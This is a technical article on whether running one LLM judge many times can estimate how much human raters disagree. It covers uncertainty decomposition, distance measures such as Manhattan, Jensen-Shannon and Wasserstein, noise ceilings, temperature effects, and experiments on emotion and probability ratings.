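# Repeated sampling of one judge model as a stand-in for human rater disagreement

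## Human disagreement, a judge's spread, and how the two are compared

Researchers and companies increasingly use large language models for work that paid human raters once did, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful, which of two chatbot answers is more helpful, or what emotion a post expresses. A judge model is a language model prompted to rate, label or compare texts, and its verdict is the single label, score or preference it returns in one run. Human raters often disagree about the same texts, partly through carelessness but also because they bring different backgrounds to an offensive joke or read an ambiguous sentence differently. A moderation team may want to know which posts would divide people before deleting them, and someone comparing two chatbots may want to know how many of the wins came from near-even splits among raters.

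Collecting many human ratings for every text is expensive, but rerunning a judge model is cheap, and its verdict on the same text often changes from run to run. One could therefore run a single judge many times and use the spread of its verdicts to estimate how much human raters would disagree. This assumes that the judge's verdicts vary about as much between runs as human ratings vary between raters on the same items, even though the two kinds of variation have different causes.

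Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply and 60 of them call it toxic. The reply's human soft label is the share of raters who chose each answer, 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". Rater disagreement is the spread of answers across the pool. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, treat these shares as an estimate of the unobserved probability that a person drawn from the wider population would give each label.

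An analyst can get a comparable pair of numbers from a judge model in three ways. The first is to sample the judge repeatedly on one fixed prompt and count the verdicts, so nine "toxic" verdicts in ten runs give an estimate of 0.9. The second uses token probabilities and needs only one run. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible token, and the analyst reads off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the two answers. The third is to ask the judge what share of raters would choose each answer. The judge's reply, such as 65%, is called a verbalized distribution. The analyst can also ask how likely the judge's own answer is to be right, but this stated confidence is a different quantity, since 95% confidence that most people would choose "toxic" is compatible with a 60 to 40 split.

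### Four sources of spread

Human raters differ from one another: some would call the reply toxic every time they were asked, and others would not. A single rater is also inconsistent over time and may flag a reply on Monday but pass it on Friday. A model's output also varies between runs on one fixed prompt, because of random token selection or the serving hardware. This variation is called decoding noise, and its size depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The remaining source of variation is judge ignorance, meaning uncertainty about where the human soft label lies. Collecting more human labels reduces judge ignorance but does not make the 100 raters agree.

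Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, puts three of these four into one equation for numerical ratings. In that model, rater a would settle on a score μₐ(x) for item x given unlimited care, and the rating the person actually gives is

y = μₐ(x) + ε

where ε is noise with mean zero and variance σₐ², the variance of fresh ratings of the same item by the same person. Write m(x) for the average settled score in the pool, τ²(x) for the variance of the settled scores around that average, and σ̄² for the average of the raters' own noise variances. Somebody who holds a set of labels D, and is about to see one more rating from a randomly drawn rater, then faces this uncertainty:

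Var(y | x, D) = σ̄² + E[τ²(x) | D] + Var(m(x) | D)

Here σ̄² is inconsistency within raters, E[τ²(x) | D] is the expected disagreement between raters, and Var(m(x) | D) is uncertainty about the pool's average rating. Only this last term shrinks as more labels come in. Decoding noise has no term because y is a person's rating, but it enters when the analyst estimates the pool's ratings from a few samples of a judge model.

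A single output of "60% toxic" for the toxic reply can't separate disagreement from ignorance, because it fits different states of knowledge about the population. With "toxic" coded as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, an analyst who is certain that the population divides 60 to 40 calculates a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it disagreement. If the evidence instead makes population shares of 0.3 and 0.9 equally likely, the average is still 0.6 and the total variance still 0.24, but the expected disagreement is only 0.15 and the other 0.09 is ignorance. For categories, Lail gives the same split in terms of entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when all answers agree and largest when they divide evenly. The entropy of the predicted distribution equals the expected entropy of the pool plus the information that one further label would give about the pool.

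That version for categories has to merge the two human sources into one. If each rater labels each item once, the observed variance is τ² + σ̄², and the two terms can't be separated from the data. Suppose that in one pool of 100 people, 60 always call the reply toxic and 40 never do, while in another pool of 100, each person has a 60% chance of calling it toxic on any given day. Both pools produce about 60 "toxic" labels. Telling them apart requires a second round with the same people, because everyone in the first pool would repeat their earlier answer, while only about 52% of the second pool would (0.6² + 0.4²).

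Lail can accept the merged sum, because both parts remain however many labels one buys. The distinction between them matters more when rerunning a judge is used as a shortcut. Rerunning one model on one prompt resembles asking one rater the same question repeatedly. With a person, that measures σₐ² but not τ². A model has learned from text by a great many people, so its probabilities could still mirror a population, but this needs evidence item by item, which rerunning the model does not supply. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) samples models at several temperatures and makes the same distinction. It attributes human disagreement to differences in perception, culture and context, whereas temperature only changes the entropy of a model's output.

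The spread within a prediction is also distinct from the spread between predictions. A judge that writes "60 to 40" in every run has a large spread within each prediction but none between them. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, a 2025 competition entry, measures variation between runs as the average distance between pairs of predicted distributions for the same item, and scores the distance to the human soft label separately.

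### When a rater could accept more than one answer

Rating forms usually allow only one answer, so raters who would accept two have to pick. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call tasks with several defensible ratings indeterminate. They attribute the human soft label to real differences in how people read the item, lapses of attention, and what they call forced-choice selection effects, meaning a person's habits in choosing among options they find reasonable.

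Formally, let θ* be the distribution of response sets in the population, where a response set holds all the options that a careful rater would consistently endorse. A matrix E gives the probability that inattention turns one response set into another, and a matrix F gives the probability of ticking each single option from a given set. The forced-choice distribution O, which is what a normal dataset records, is then

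O = F(E θ*)

Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without rater error, θ* cannot in general be recovered from O unless the form offers a separate option for each possible response set. In the toxic reply example, 60 raters might accept only "toxic" and 40 only "not toxic". Alternatively, 30 might accept only "toxic", 10 might accept only "not toxic", and 60 might find both reasonable and tick one at random. Both cases give 60 "toxic" ticks on average, but in the second, 90 raters accept "toxic" and much of the apparent conflict is indifference between the two answers.

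This complicates comparing a judge's spread with human spread, because a judge model also has selection habits, which may differ from the human ones. Raters in doubt might lean towards "not toxic" while a judge in doubt leans towards "toxic", and forced-choice labels alone will not show the difference. A simple fix is to add a third option such as "maybe", with the instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, selecting judges with one rating per item on such a form worked as well as selecting them with three ratings per item on a form without the option.

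### The measures

The oldest way to score a judge is by its agreement with the majority answer, which ignores how the raters split. The associated check on confidence can give a model a worse score for getting the split right. Baan and colleagues built an oracle that outputs the exact share of human raters who chose each answer. They measured its expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares the confidence with the rate of correct answers. The oracle's error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. On an item like the toxic reply, the oracle gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6, but that answer always counts as correct, so the oracle is scored as underconfident.

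A model's fit to the distribution of human votes can also improve while its score against the majority label stays the same. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained models to detect arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in tweets with five votes each. F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, levelled off at around 0.67 for every model, but a model that predicts the vote count matched the distribution of votes better with no loss in F1.

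So the comparison has to run between distributions. Write pₖ for the share of human raters who chose option k and qₖ for the judge's share. The entropy of the human soft label is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and for the toxic reply it is 0.97, just under the maximum of 1 for two options. Entropy correlation takes the human entropy and the judge's entropy on every item and correlates the two lists; Inoshita and colleagues use Spearman's version, which compares ranks. Variance correlation does the same with variances. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compute it for yes/no questions as the ordinary Pearson correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), where p and q are now the shares of "yes". Both correlations test whether the judge's spread rises on the items where the human spread rises.

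The other measures compute a distance on each item and then average over items. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences:

Manhattan(p, q) = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The L1 distance between the two distributions runs from 0 to 2. Half of it, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1. For a yes/no question, the total variation distance is the gap between the two shares of "yes".

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint r = ½(p + q):

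JS(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ / rₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ / rₖ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, has the same range but is much larger when the two distributions are close.

The table applies these to the toxic reply (human share 0.6, entropy 0.97, variance 0.24) for four possible judge outputs.

| Judge's share for "toxic" | Judge's entropy | Judge's variance | Manhattan | Halved Manhattan | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Its square root |
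|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.091 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.236 | 0.49 |

Wasserstein distance is for ordered scales. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. Suppose 60 raters give a reply 5 out of 5 for toxicity and 40 give it 4. One judge puts 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 3, and another puts 0.6 on 5 and 0.4 on 1. The Manhattan distance from the raters is 0.8 for both judges. The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for the first judge and 1.2 for the second, because the 0.4 has to move one step to reach 4 in the first case and three steps in the second.

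*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predict human label distributions. Its choice of measures follows this logic, with Manhattan distance for unordered categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy, which earlier editions used, after Rizzi and colleagues (2024) showed that it behaves counterintuitively on human soft labels. They also repeat that study's caution that comparisons remain less fair when a task has more than two categories.

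There is no standard measure for comparing human disagreement with a judge's spread. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) therefore reports several, including both the Manhattan distance and half that distance. Other papers report only one of these two, so readers have to check which. Lail and *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) use the full Manhattan distance. Baan and colleagues halve it, as in effect do Ni and colleagues, who measure the gap between two shares of "yes" and call it distributional alignment, although lower is better. The abbreviation JSD is more confusing, because it means the Jensen-Shannon divergence in Inoshita and colleagues but the square root of that divergence in Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). On a single item,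 the latter's 0.30 would be a divergence of about 0.09 if both papers use the same logarithm base.

A factor of two is easy to undo in a reported average, but a square root is not, because it is applied to each item before averaging. Suppose one judge has divergences of 0.04 and 0.04 on two items and another has 0 and 0.09. Lower is better on both measures, so the first judge does better on average divergence (0.040 against 0.045) but worse on average distance (0.20 against 0.15). Wasserstein scores also depend on the length of the scale, since the largest possible value is 5 steps on a six-point scale and 10 on an eleven-point one. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula, answer options and items.

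The choice of measure can decide which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, can change when the human and judge distributions are swapped. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked best in one direction and Mistral Small in the other. They then scored how often each judge's decision to allow or suppress a comment matched the rater pool's. Sonnet scored 0.61 and Mistral Small 0.06, assuming that the forced choices fully reveal the response sets.

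### How a good score can mislead

Variance correlation does not depend on scale. Suppose the raters' minority shares on three posts are 50%, 20% and 10%, and the judge's are 6.7%, 4.2% and 2.3%. The judge's variances are each a quarter of the human ones, so the correlation is 1. But anyone who used the judge to estimate disagreement would conclude that people nearly agree about the first post, on which they are evenly split. Ni and colleagues make the same point with human shares of 40% and 50% against judge shares of 10% and 20%.

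Measures of spread also don't show which label the majority chose. Toxic shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, 0.16, and the same entropy, though most raters find the reply harmless in the first case and toxic in the second. In the second row of the table, a judge at 0.4 matches the human entropy and variance exactly, but its majority label is the opposite of the humans'. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates the same problem with more than two categories, where quite different predictions can have the same entropy and therefore an entropy error of zero.

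A subtler problem is that the average rating limits the variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with an average of 4.8 cannot have a variance above 0.76, while an average of 3 permits a variance of up to 4. With two options, the share p who choose one of them fully determines the variance, which is p(1 − p). A judge that only separates easy items from hard ones will therefore show some correlation with human variance without tracking how divided people are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 posts, raters are unanimous on 900, split 80 to 20 on 50, and split evenly on the other 50. A judge that is unanimous on the 900 and splits evenly on the other 100 reaches a variance correlation of 0.97, although its output is identical for the 80/20 posts and the 50/50 posts. Correlations over a corpus full of easy items should therefore be treated with suspicion, and a more informative test looks only at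 contested items. Ni and colleagues build subsets of 200 such items per dataset, on which the minority share lies between a third and a half. For these subsets they report only the distance between shares, because they consider predicting variance ill-defined when every item has high variance.

Distances have their own weakness, which is that they reward hedging. The judge that outputs 0.5 has the best row in the table, and a judge that gave 0.5 for every item would do well on any set of contested items without identifying which posts divide people. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuned classifiers in 2020. On one of their three sets, a baseline that gave every label equal probability scored 0.356 on Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better), while the best of nine trained models scored 0.665. Such a constant judge has no variance correlation because its variance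 never changes, so each family of measures partly compensates for the other's weaknesses.

Distance and ordering can also favor different judges on the same data. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. A judge that outputs 0.40 and 0.33 is closer on average (off by 0.07) than one that outputs 0.15 and 0.40 (off by 0.09), but only the second judge has more spread on the item that divides people more. Someone choosing which posts to send to human reviewers would want that ordering right, but average distance is the better guide for reporting what share of the public objects to a post.

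### Few raters and the noise ceiling

All of these measures take the human soft label as the target, and in most datasets that label is imprecise. ChaosNLI, built by Nie and colleagues, is the exception, with 100 raters for each of its 4,645 items. Most items are sentence pairs from textual inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, one text describes a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement says that the person is falling to safety; 50 raters judged that the statement follows and 50 that it does neither. In the remaining items, raters choose the likelier of two explanations for a short story. Nie and colleagues required every rater to pass an entry test and used hidden items to check their work throughout. For the two textual-inference sets, they deliberately picked items on which only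 three of five earlier raters had agreed, so ChaosNLI overstates how contested such texts usually are.

The other datasets that recur in this literature have far fewer ratings per item. GoEmotions holds 58,011 English Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people with 27 emotions plus "neutral". Inoshita and colleagues keep all 28 categories, while Ni and colleagues turn them into yes/no questions about positive, negative and ambiguous emotion, which is another reason not to compare their scores. The Gab Hate Corpus has hate-speech labels for posts from the social network Gab, and HelpSteer2 has several people's preferences about which chatbot answer is more helpful. Ni and colleagues kept only those items in each dataset that had more than three ratings.

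With only a few raters, people appear to agree more than they do. If 80% of the population would call a reply toxic, five raters will be unanimous with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 0.33. About a third of such items therefore enter the dataset with a human entropy of zero, and a judge whose samples correctly split 80 to 20 loses points on each of them. With three raters, the probability of unanimity rises to 52%. On average, the variance computed from n raters is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, so five raters recover 80% of it. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the average but not the errors in individual items, which still affect the correlations.

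The majority label from a few raters can also be unreliable. For the reply that 60% of the population considers toxic, five raters return a "not toxic" majority about 32% of the time. Nie and colleagues took items chosen for their weak majorities and replaced the five old labels with 100 new ones. The majority answer changed on 25% of the items in one textual-inference set and 32% in the other. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, using a single rating to decide whether to allow or suppress an item gave a different decision from the population's on 30% of items.

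A perfect judge would therefore not score perfectly. Against five raters, a judge that outputs exactly 0.6 for the toxic reply still shows an expected halved Manhattan distance of 0.17. Against 100 raters that falls to about 0.04. The noise ceiling puts a number on this limit: it is the best match one can expect, found by scoring one group of human raters against another as though the first group were the judge. (For distances the ceiling is a low number, the value that a judge should come down to.)

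Researchers measure the difference between samples of human votes in several ways, and the method affects the result. Nie and colleagues hired a second, separate group of 100 raters for 200 items from each of their three datasets. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.042, 0.061 and 0.070, while the best classifier on each dataset reached 0.21, 0.22 and 0.31, so sampling noise accounts for little of the classifiers' distance from the human votes. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes and scored them against all 100. This slightly understates human error, because the 20 votes are also among the 100, but it gives a distribution of errors across items to compare with a model's. Lail split the 100 labels into two halves of 50 and got a Manhattan distance of 0.158, which is about what chance alone produces on an item that divides 60 to 40.

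The ceiling is the distance between two halves of the raters, and both halves carry sampling noise. A judge that output the true population shares would therefore beat the ceiling, with a distance of roughly 0.11 against 0.158 for an item like the toxic reply. A judge that only reaches the ceiling has done as well as another sample of 50 people, which is a good result but not the best possible one. The method barely works for GoEmotions, which has three to five raters per item, because each half would hold two people and the distance between the halves would be so large that a poor judge could match it.

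## Repeated sampling at a fixed prompt

Rerunning a judge is the simplest way to get a spread out of it, and it works with any model that returns text. To estimate how one judge divides on one comment, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Write a prompt with the comment, the question and the permitted answers, and leave every character of it unchanged between runs.
2. Choose a temperature, and turn off any cache that would return a stored reply in place of a new one.
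3. Send the prompt n times, each time as a new conversation, so that the model never has its earlier verdicts in view.
4. Read the verdict out of each reply, and count the replies that contain none.
5. Divide the count of each verdict by the number of usable replies.

Caching makes any judge look perfectly consistent, because a repeated prompt returns the stored reply. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) disabled it in *Reliability without Validity*, where they ran judges three to five times on each item.

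A single run at temperature T returns "toxic" with probability q_T. The share of "toxic" verdicts among n independent runs is q_T on average, with a standard error of √(q_T(1 − q_T)/n). If q_T is 0.9, the standard error is 0.095 after 10 runs, 0.03 after 100 and just under 0.01 after 1,000. The share therefore converges to q_T, which is a property of the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs instead of three and found no significant change in how well a judge's runs agreed with one another.

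No step of the procedure involves the human share p. The expected squared distance between the estimate q̂ and p has two parts:

E[(q̂ − p)²] = q_T(1 − q_T)/n + (q_T − p)²

More runs shrink the first term and leave the second alone. Take the toxic reply from the previous section, with p = 0.6, and a judge with q_T = 0.9. Ten runs give 0.009 + 0.09, a typical error of 0.31, and a million runs give a typical error of 0.30. For n human raters drawn at random, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/n, so an unlimited number of runs is worth

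p(1 − p) / (q_T − p)²

raters. For this judge that comes to 2.7 raters, so three people would estimate the split better than any number of runs. For a judge with q_T = 0.65 it comes to 96. The value of rerunning a judge depends almost entirely on a gap that the runs cannot reveal.

### Rare verdicts and small samples

Published studies often use few runs, so they can miss rare verdicts. If a judge returns a minority verdict 5% of the time, the probability of never seeing it is 86% in three runs, about 60% in ten (0.95¹⁰), and 21% in thirty. It takes 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

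If a set of ten runs misses the minority verdict, the estimated entropy is 0, while the judge's true entropy is 0.29. If the minority verdict appears once, its estimated share is 10% and the estimated entropy is 0.47. Ten runs cannot produce an estimate between these two, so on a corpus of mostly easy texts, much of the difference in estimated spread between items is due to chance. The estimated variance is also too low on average, by the same factor of (n − 1)/n as with human raters.

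Sampling settings other than temperature can eliminate a rare verdict. Many systems discard improbable tokens before drawing one. If the system keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, a verdict with a 5% share never appears, no matter how many times the judge is run.

### What temperature does to the spread

Before drawing a token, a language model gives each candidate a score z, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T). For two possible one-token verdicts, the odds of one against the other are therefore exp((z₁ − z₀)/T). Writing q for the share at temperature 1, this gives

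q_T / (1 − q_T) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/T)

A share of 0.9 at temperature 1 has odds of 9. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared to 81, a share of 0.988. At temperature 2 they are the square root of 9, which is 3, a share of 0.75. The variance q_T(1 − q_T) is 0.09 at temperature 1, 0.012 at temperature 0.5 and 0.19 at temperature 2. Two analysts using the same judge on the same comment can therefore report variances that differ by a factor of about 16 if one samples at temperature 0.5 and the other at 2.

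The table does the same for three comments.

| Judge's share at temperature 1 | Variance at 0.5 | Variance at 1 | Variance at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.090 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 0.131 | 0.210 | 0.239 |
| 0.6 | 0.213 | 0.240 | 0.247 |

Every column puts the comments in the same order. Raising all odds to the same positive power never makes a smaller majority overtake a larger one, and with two options the size of the majority fixes both the variance and the entropy. Temperature therefore sets the level of a judge's spread and has no say in which comments have more of it. An analyst can nearly always find a temperature at which the average variance equals the human average, and finding one is no evidence that the judge tracks disagreement. A rank correlation between human and judge entropy would be the same at every temperature above zero, given enough runs. (The ordinary Pearson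 correlation between variances can still move, because the columns are not multiples of one another.)

With few runs at a low temperature, many comments can tie at zero spread, which hides their order. At temperature 0.5, the comment with a share of 0.9 gets ten identical verdicts in 88% of sets, compared with 35% at temperature 1 and 6% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature breaks these ties but also brings the variances closer together, as the last column shows, so it takes many runs to distinguish a comment with a variance of 0.239 from one with a variance of 0.247.

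The result about ordering fails with three or more options. Suppose a judge splits evenly between "follows" and "neither" on one sentence pair, with almost nothing on "contradicts". The entropy of its answers is 1.00 at any temperature. On another pair, its shares at temperature 1 are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The entropy there is 1.18 at temperature 1 but 0.50 at temperature 0.5, so the temperature determines which pair looks more contested.

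It also fails when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Temperature then affects both which reasoning the model writes and which verdict it gives after that reasoning, and the distribution of verdicts is a mixture over many possible reasoning texts.

### Runs as raters

The objection that a hundred runs of one model are not a hundred people is weaker than it seems when applied to the split on a single comment. Suppose a rater picked at random labels a comment "toxic" with probability 0.6 and "not toxic" with probability 0.4. If a moderation team picks n raters this way and asks each for one label, the number of "toxic" labels follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.6. The number of "toxic" verdicts in n runs of a judge whose share is 0.6 follows the same distribution, so the two sets of counts would be statistically indistinguishable on that comment.

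Pretraining is one reason a model's samples might match the share of human raters who choose each label. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of human text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 60% of the people who wrote about comments like this one called them toxic, the best prediction is a 0.6 probability of "toxic". In principle, pretraining could teach a model the distribution of opinion, and sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce it. In practice, the people who write online are not the people in a rater pool, and little of their writing consists of a comment followed by a moderation label.

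Developers then train the model further so that its answers get high scores from human raters or automatic graders. This post-training is a reason to expect narrower distributions. Suppose a verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label of one randomly drawn rater, and 0 otherwise. On the toxic reply, "toxic" gets 0.6 on average and "not toxic" gets 0.4, so a model that maximizes the reward always answers "toxic". But training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the pretrained model. The best policy then multiplies the pretrained odds of "toxic" by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, the share of "toxic" verdicts rises from 0.6 to 0.92, and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.08.

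In this simple case the comments stay in the same order, because larger majorities are pushed further. Rewards for tone or caution could push the verdicts on some comments much further than on others, which would also change the order. How much this happens in real judges has to be measured. The experiments described below all use post-trained models, so they can show that such judges vary too little, but not that post-training is the cause. Showing that would require comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version on the same items.

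A more basic objection is that runs don't represent the same rater from one post to the next. People differ in consistent ways, so someone who objects to one ethnic joke will probably object to the next. Suppose half of a rater pool is strict and flags 80% of the posts in a corpus, the other half is lenient and flags 20%, and each post is flagged by half the pool. A judge that matches the pool's share on every post will label each one "toxic" half the time. But run 7 on one post is unrelated to run 7 on the next, so if an analyst treats the seventh runs on 100 posts as one rater's labels, that rater flags about 50 posts. The same is true of every other run number, whereas the real raters would each flag about 80 or about 20.

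The error matters whenever someone adds up results over items. If ten people drawn from this pool each label 100 posts, their estimate of the overall flagging rate has a standard error of about 0.096, mostly because the number of strict raters among the ten varies by chance. For ten simulated raters assembled from runs, the standard error is 0.016. An analyst who used the runs to plan a study would therefore overestimate its precision by a factor of six, even though the judge was right on every post.

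So the identity objection rules out using runs to study groups of raters or to predict how one panel's results would differ from another's. The runs may still be able to estimate the split on each item separately, depending on whether q_T is anywhere near p.

### Sampled emotion labels

Inoshita and colleagues ran the largest test of repeated sampling on emotion labels. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where five to seven people rate each text on three numerical scales, including one for pleasantness. Four models labelled each text ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), producing 640,000 responses. For EmoBank they compared average ratings, so the results about spread come from the GoEmotions comments.

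They chose the 2,000 comments by how much the raters agreed: 500 on which all raters picked the same emotion, 500 on which no two raters shared a label, and 1,000 in between. For each comment, they counted how often each of the 28 emotion categories appeared in a model's replies and turned the counts into shares.

With all 40 replies per comment pooled, the rank correlation between human and model entropy was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models. A much smaller classifier trained on GoEmotions labels reached 0.47. Squaring these correlations gives about 4% to 6% of the variation in ranks for the sampled models and 22% for the classifier. The human entropy is noisy because each comment had so few raters, and since that noise is the same for both, it can't explain the gap. The classifier's 0.47 may be inflated, though, because Inoshita and colleagues sampled from the whole corpus and don't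 mention excluding comments the classifier was trained on.

The results by temperature are more informative than the pooled ones.

| Model | Divergence from raters at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Entropy correlation at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.161 | 0.203 |
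| Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.454 | 0.114 | 0.210 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels fell for every model as the temperature rose. One would expect this even from a judge that cannot identify which comments divide people, because spreading its labels more widely tends to reduce the divergence. The entropy correlation rose for three models, then levelled off at about 0.21 for all four.

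The correlations at temperature 0 look odd because ten runs at that setting should be nearly identical. If all ten returned the same single emotion, the entropy would be zero on every comment and there would be nothing to correlate. The most likely explanation is that the model was prompted to select all emotions that apply. A reply that lists annoyance and disapproval puts half the weight on each, so the entropy is 1 even if all ten replies are the same. Variation from the serving hardware may add a little entropy. The paper does not discuss this, but counting how many of the ten replies were identical would show whether the explanation is right.

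If that explanation is right, much of the measured "uncertainty" is the number of emotions a model tends to list for a comment, which can be seen in a single reply. Repeated sampling added almost nothing for GPT-5.4-mini, whose correlation was 0.216 at temperature 0 and 0.228 with all 40 replies. Qwen3-8B improved with sampling, but only to the level GPT-5.4-mini reached without it.

The models' answers matched the raters' least closely on comments where the raters disagreed most. Qwen3-8B's divergence from the raters was 0.31 on comments with full agreement and 0.57 on comments with no agreement, while the other models' divergences rose from 0.45–0.56 to 0.63–0.65. Part of that rise is unavoidable with so few raters per comment. Qwen3-8B diverged less than the other models partly because it hedged, choosing "neutral" far more often than the raters did.

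The models' shares followed the raters' shares well for emotions that a telltale word signals. Across comments, the correlation between the two was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how closely its name resembles the comments that express it and how often those comments contain a telltale word. Across the 28 categories, this score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with how well the models matched the raters.

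### Thirty runs against thirty people

Emotion labelling has many options and few raters per item. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its dataset, PROBCOPA, has about as many human ratings per item as model runs. Each of the 210 items pairs a situation with a possible effect, such as an accident on the highway and worse traffic than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each effect was on a slider from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate text before answering, each rated every item 30 times on the same scale at their default temperatures.

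The spread of human ratings in PROBCOPA is reproducible. When 30 new people rated a random 30 of the items, their ratings were about as spread out as the original ones, and the average ratings of the two groups had a rank correlation of 0.98. A test also found no item whose ratings had more than one peak, although with fewer than 30 ratings per item it could easily miss a small group. PROBCOPA should be a favorable case for treating repeated runs of a judge as raters, because the people do not seem to fall into opposed camps that the judge would have to reproduce.

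The models still fell far short of matching the human ratings. Kamath and colleagues measured spread with differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous scales. Gemini 3's ratings had lower differential entropy than the human ratings on all 210 items, and the other seven models' ratings almost never had higher differential entropy than the human ratings. The models also rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. The human ratings were most spread out on items with a middling typical rating, and the models' distributions were furthest from the human ones on these items.

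Under the two-way formula, changing the temperature can correct the level. Kamath and colleagues tried this on the 30 items. Raising the temperature made the ratings more varied and, for some models, closer to the human distribution, but the models often produced endless strings of random tokens before their ratings were as varied as the human ones. A reasoning model has more chances to fail this way than a judge that answers in one token, because it draws every token of its reasoning at the raised temperature. If each token had even a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a chain of 2,000 tokens would stay intact only 14% of the time.

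They also tried to supply the missing identities by putting a different persona in the prompt for each of the 30 runs on an item. The personas were either demographic (for example, a taxi driver in Birmingham who works nights) or psychological. Some models' ratings became slightly more varied, but none reached the human level. This tests whether personas widen the spread on single items, but not whether a persona stays consistent from one item to the next, which reproducing a group of raters would require.

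Changing the amount of reasoning did not significantly change a model's median rating on any of the 30 items. Combining the runs of all eight models brought the distribution of ratings closer to the human one, but a second group of people matched it much more closely.

The runs did contain one signal of human disagreement outside the ratings, which was the length of the reasoning. Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning on items that divided people more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 between average length and human spread. The correlation was between 0.14 and 0.36 for the other six models that report length or allow an estimate of it. These correlations may not reflect how people differ, because human spread in PROBCOPA is highest for effects of medium likelihood. A model that reasons longer whenever an effect is neither obvious nor absurd would produce the same correlation.

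Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, varied even less. When Kamath and colleagues gave it the 30 items, it typically returned the same number in all 30 runs, mostly without any visible reasoning. They left it out of the main results because they couldn't tell whether the service had skipped the reasoning step. Whatever the cause of the repetition, the entropy estimate for such a judge is zero on nearly every item, and adding more runs won't help.

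### Repeatability and accuracy

When a judge's verdicts do vary between runs, the amount often depends on the temperature its user chose. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A run typically differed from the judge's own average for that essay by about 43 points. Sunkavalli then repeated part of the exercise at temperature 0 with the 11 models still available. Depending on the model, between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance came from the chosen temperature. Only one judge became fully deterministic, so the rest of the variance must come from something else, such as the serving hardware.

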